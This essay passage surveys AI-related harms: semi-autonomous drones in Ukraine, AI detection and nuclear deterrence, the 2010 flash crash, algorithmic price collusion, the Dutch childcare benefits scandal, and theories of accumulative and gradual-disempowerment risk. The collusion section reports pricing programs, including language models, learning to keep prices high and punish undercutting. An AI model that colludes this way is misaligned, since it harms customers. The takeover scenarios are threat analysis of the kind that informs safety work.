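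The war in Ukraine has created strong demand for autonomy in drones because both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. In the most common arrangement, a pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Destroying a truck can now take one or two drones instead of five or more.

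None of this requires much intelligence. The software only has to keep a shape in the middle of a picture, and a cheap chip can do that. Software that found its own targets would need more judgement, since it would have to tell a soldier who was surrendering from one who was still fighting. But armies may deploy it before it has that judgement. Military Times interviewed Matviyuk, a maker of semi-autonomous weapons for Ukraine, who has had to decide again and again how much AI to put in them. (He had no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, but he attributed it to bad targeting and not to a malfunction of AI.)

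Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a precise drone can spare bystanders whom artillery would have killed. This is plausible when the drone replaces artillery, but an army with cheap precise weapons may also attack places it would otherwise have left alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned for years that autonomy also removes a limit on scale. A thousand piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots, but a small group could launch a thousand autonomous ones.

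Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, since 2017 in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft text would prohibit those that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and require human judgement and control for the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. That November, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to press for completing the work, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

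The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and the states with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to accept limits. Its mandate required it to finish in time for a review conference due in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but none is in force. Even if states firmly decided to start negotiating, drafting and ratifying a treaty would take years. Until then the ordinary laws of war apply, which hold commanders responsible for attacks but don't specify how much of the decision a machine may make.

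### Could better detection weaken nuclear deterrence?

Deterrence depends on weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, as Nick Bostrom's example of trackable submarines showed. Like submarines, truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding. Software that searched satellite images well enough could reveal their locations to an attacker.

If the attacker finds and destroys each weapon with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all *n* is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a small submarine fleet and a large force of mobile missiles.

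| Chance of destroying each one | All of 4 submarines | All of 100 mobile missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 66% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 96% | 37% |

Large, scattered forces are very hard to eliminate. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each missile, the attacker should expect one of the hundred to survive, and few leaders would risk losing a city for a 37% chance of complete success. Small fleets are more vulnerable. Britain, for example, may have only one missile submarine at sea at a time. The calculation also understates the danger by treating the chances as independent. A new method that finds one submarine will probably find its sister ships too.

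Even without a first strike, a government that feared for its missiles might plan to fire them as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let junior officers launch them. Either plan makes an accidental war more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, having apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. A policy of launching quickly would leave less time to make such a judgement.

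In RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn point out that detection software can have these effects even if it doesn't work well, because an adversary only has to believe that it might. The danger therefore depends unusually little on how intelligent the software is.

The best counterargument comes from physics. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that microphones may record nothing useful. No program can extract a signal that the sensors never picked up. On land, a missile truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite spots it. The attacker would have to track every truck continuously until the warheads arrived.

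The side hiding its weapons can use AI too, for instance to design decoys that fool an enemy's vision models. Better detection can also calm a crisis, because each side has less reason to strike first if both can see that the other isn't preparing to attack. Geist and Lohn thought that AI might eventually make deterrence more stable in this way. For now, the large nuclear powers probably have little to fear for their submarines. The risk seems greater for countries with a few dozen mobile missiles, a short coastline and a much richer enemy.

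In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is sensible, but it doesn't address the use of AI in detection, which would leave the person making that decision with less time and more reason to fear waiting.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling because of Greece's debt crisis, an American fund company decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

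*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by American regulators, reconstructs what followed. The program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling too, mostly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

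The fund's program treated all this trading as a sign of a busy market. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it sold 900. If the same contracts passed from computer to computer until the count reached 50,000, it sold 4,500, although there were no more real buyers than before. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

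At 2:45 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures price began to recover, but individual shares kept falling. Many firms' computers had automatically stopped trading because the prices looked wrong, which left hardly any buyers for some shares. About two minutes after the pause, the Dow Jones index reached its lowest point, down about 9% for the day. A few shares in sound companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. By three o'clock most shares were back at sensible prices.

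Nobody has fully settled what caused the crash. The exchange disputed that one sale could have caused it. Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders didn't start the fall, but that their ordinary trading made it worse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with using software to place large orders he never meant to fulfil. He later pleaded guilty, but it seems unlikely that he caused the crash alone, since he had used similar tricks on many quieter days.

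By all accounts, the programs involved were very simple. A person selling 75,000 contracts by hand would have noticed that prices were collapsing and stopped selling.

Regulators acted quickly, and by mid-June exchanges had begun to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A more refined rule later replaced this one. For the biggest shares, it forbids trades more than about 5% away from the recent average price during most of the day, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. Under other rules, brokers must check orders before sending them, and the whole market halts if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. Falling prices triggered this market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and markets reopened in an orderly way each time.

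The safeguards have flaws. On 24 August 2015 they paused trading almost 1,300 times, and some of the pauses made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares. They also don't protect a firm from its own faulty software. In August 2012 Knight Capital's software bought and sold shares uncontrollably for 45 minutes, which cost the company more than $460 million.

Still, no crash of the same kind has done lasting damage to the American economy. Trading can stop for five minutes with little harm, and the authorities could cancel the absurd trades afterwards. Neither remedy works for a missile battery, which can't pause while a missile approaches or undo a strike that has landed.

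### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Algorithms could also cost people money by keeping prices above the competitive level, which is harder to notice than a crash. Two shop owners who agree to do this are breaking the law almost everywhere. The law is much less clear when two programs arrive at the same high prices by trial and error, because nobody has agreed to anything.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, tested whether pricing programs could collude. In its main simulation, two firms sell similar products, and a separate program sets each firm's price, choosing from 15 options. Each program can see only the prices that both firms charged last time. It has no information about demand, can't communicate with its rival and has no instruction to cooperate.

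The programs use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of how much profit it will eventually make if it charges price *a* after last period's prices *s*. After each period it updates the estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + 0.95 × best *Q* next period]

Here α sets how much the latest experience counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often over time.

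Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0% means full competition and 100% means that the firms do as well as a single monopolist. With two firms, the result was typically between 70% and 90%. In the central case it was 85%, falling to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers took over one program after training and made it cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then rose together over the next several periods. The price war usually cost the first firm more than it had gained from the cut. The programs had learned to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war, which is how human cartels keep their members from undercutting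 each other.

The programs learned slowly, needing about 850,000 periods in the central case. That would take more than 2,300 years if a shop changed its prices daily, and about a year and seven months if it changed them every minute. Their simulated market also hardly changed while they learned. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin add, in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), that what looks like collusion can come from programs that haven't tried enough alternatives. Customers pay too much either way, but the remedy would be different, because better learning could lower prices if the programs had tried too few alternatives and raise them if the programs were actually colluding.

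Some evidence from real markets comes from a study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. They used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. The software may have learned to avoid price wars, or its sellers may have designed it to do so. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they couldn't inspect the programs.

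General models may learn to keep prices high without centuries of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a similar simulation. Within 300 periods, the models reached prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

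In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found two separate ways that trading programs can come to collude. They simulated a financial market in which several traders receive private information about an asset's true value, while others trade for unrelated reasons and make the price noisy. Q-learning programs that cannot communicate decide how much each informed trader trades. If an informed trader buys a lot, the price rises and reveals the information, so the informed traders would make the most money as a group if each traded cautiously. But each could make more for itself by trading a little more than the rest.

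When there was little noise, the programs learned something like the punishment in Calvano's simulation. They traded cautiously until an unusual price movement suggested that one of them had stopped doing so, and then traded aggressively for a while.

When there was a lot of noise, prices carried too little information about who was cheating for this to work. The programs made excess profits anyway, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a bold trade earns £10 on average, with wild swings, and a cautious one earns a steady £8. A program that wins its first few bold trades will keep making them, so its estimate of their value becomes accurate. One that loses its first few will underestimate bold trades and stop making them, so its estimate is never corrected. Underestimates of bold trades therefore last longer than overestimates. All the programs have this bias,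 so they all trade cautiously, which raises their combined profits.

The second route to collusion depends on the programs being bad at learning. A more capable program would retry bold trades often enough to learn that they were profitable, and the collusion would break down. But the same program might be better at the first route, so more intelligence won't necessarily make markets more competitive. Real markets also contain many kinds of trader, and some would profit from exploiting programs that avoid bold trades. Dou and colleagues show that collusion could arise among similar algorithms, but not that it is common on stock exchanges.

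### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare. From 2013 the tax authority, which handles the payments, used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials investigated those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past cases and treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they couldn't judge whether the reason was good.

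Even a fairly accurate model will flag mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 1,600 fraudulent applications and 4,900 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the families it flags have done nothing wrong. Such a flag reasonably justifies a closer look, but the authority often stopped a family's payments while it investigated.

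The law then made matters much worse, because the authority took it to mean that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs were entitled to nothing. A family that had received €12,000 but couldn't prove it had paid the last €300 of its own share might have to return all €12,000. If officials decided that the family had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they usually refused to let it repay in instalments. Parents lost their homes, jobs and marriages. The country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

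The algorithm was only part of the cause. Many of the families who suffered most came under scrutiny because the authority suspected their childcare agency, and officials then treated all the agency's clients as likely fraudsters. A more intelligent model could have reduced the number of innocent families under investigation. But under an all-or-nothing rule, a model that was better at finding small mistakes would also have ruined more of the families who had made them, so protecting those families required a fairer law.

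The authorities took years to admit what had happened. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families. An adviser inside the tax authority warned that it was acting unlawfully, but her superiors set the warning aside. A lawyer, two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The state has promised tens of thousands of affected parents at least €30,000 each, and many waited years for the money.

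### Can these harms add up to a catastrophe?

The scandal was a disaster for its victims but did not threaten the survival of the Netherlands. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many such harms could together destroy a civilisation. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

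Her example combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. In it, people stop trusting the news and their governments, and states can no longer respond together. A large attack on power grids then causes a collapse that a healthier society would have avoided.

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue more modestly in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing kinds of AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by damaging relations between states or by filling public debate with falsehoods. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, or about 40% over 50 years. If AI-driven mistrust raised the annual chance to 1.2%, the 50-year chance would be about 45%, even if AI controlled no weapons. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones,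 which is the main weakness of the argument. It is also hard to show that AI's overall effect is harmful, since AI might help to prevent a pandemic while making a war more likely.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures mostly serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't ignore them all. If AI could do their work more cheaply, the state would lose a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Rulers who depend less on their people's work can neglect them, as some governments that live on oil revenue already do.

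The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers would have more money to spend on lobbying, and governments that no longer needed workers' taxes would have less reason to resist the lobbyists. People could end up with no influence over their future even if no AI rebelled and each step looked sensible.

These accounts assume very different levels of AI capability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately rely on effects that researchers had already documented by 2022, when AI was much narrower. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't require superintelligence, but parts of her scenario seem to assume fairly general systems, since a program that only scores benefit claims can't manipulate voters or disrupt a whole labour market. *Gradual Disempowerment* requires the most. It offers an alternative to stories about a sudden leap in AI's abilities, but its mechanism works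 only once machines can replace people in almost every role that gives them bargaining power. That would take general intelligence and probably good robots, because an economy with only narrow tools, however good, would still need its citizens.

### Do institutions notice and correct such failures?

Harms also accumulate only if they arise faster than people repair them. Suppose a society suffers *n* new failures a year and fixes a share *r* of the outstanding ones. The number outstanding settles at *n* ÷ *r*. With 10 new failures a year, a society that fixes half of them annually will have about 20 at any time, and one that fixes a tenth will have about 100. Because the number levels off in both cases, a steady rate of failures isn't enough to cause a collapse unless failures become more frequent or repairs slow down.

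In calling for resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor in effect propose raising *r*, and the flash crash supports their proposal. Rich and powerful people publicly lost money within minutes, the exchanges had a record of every trade, and the first new safeguards appeared in about six weeks.

The other cases are less encouraging. Dutch officials took about six years to change course, because the victims were scattered, had little money and were often told they were at fault. Collusion between algorithms might never be detected, because a customer who pays 5% too much for petrol has nothing to compare the price with.

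After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and began to use more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a real correction, and a sensible use of AI if the old database was the main problem. But outsiders can't judge whether the changes address the cause while the inquiry stays secret. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because an army that doesn't check can't learn whether its tools are making things better or worse. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon had already cut the staff who did this kind of work when the war began.

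Cuts like that lower *r*, and they don't require any advance in AI. A welfare office that dismisses its experienced caseworkers after installing a model loses the people most likely to notice its errors. For narrow systems, though, the loss is usually reversible. The Dutch parents could still vote, sue and talk to reporters, and their government still needed the confidence of parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about a world in which those checks no longer work, so past corrections are weaker evidence against its argument than against fears about narrow AI.
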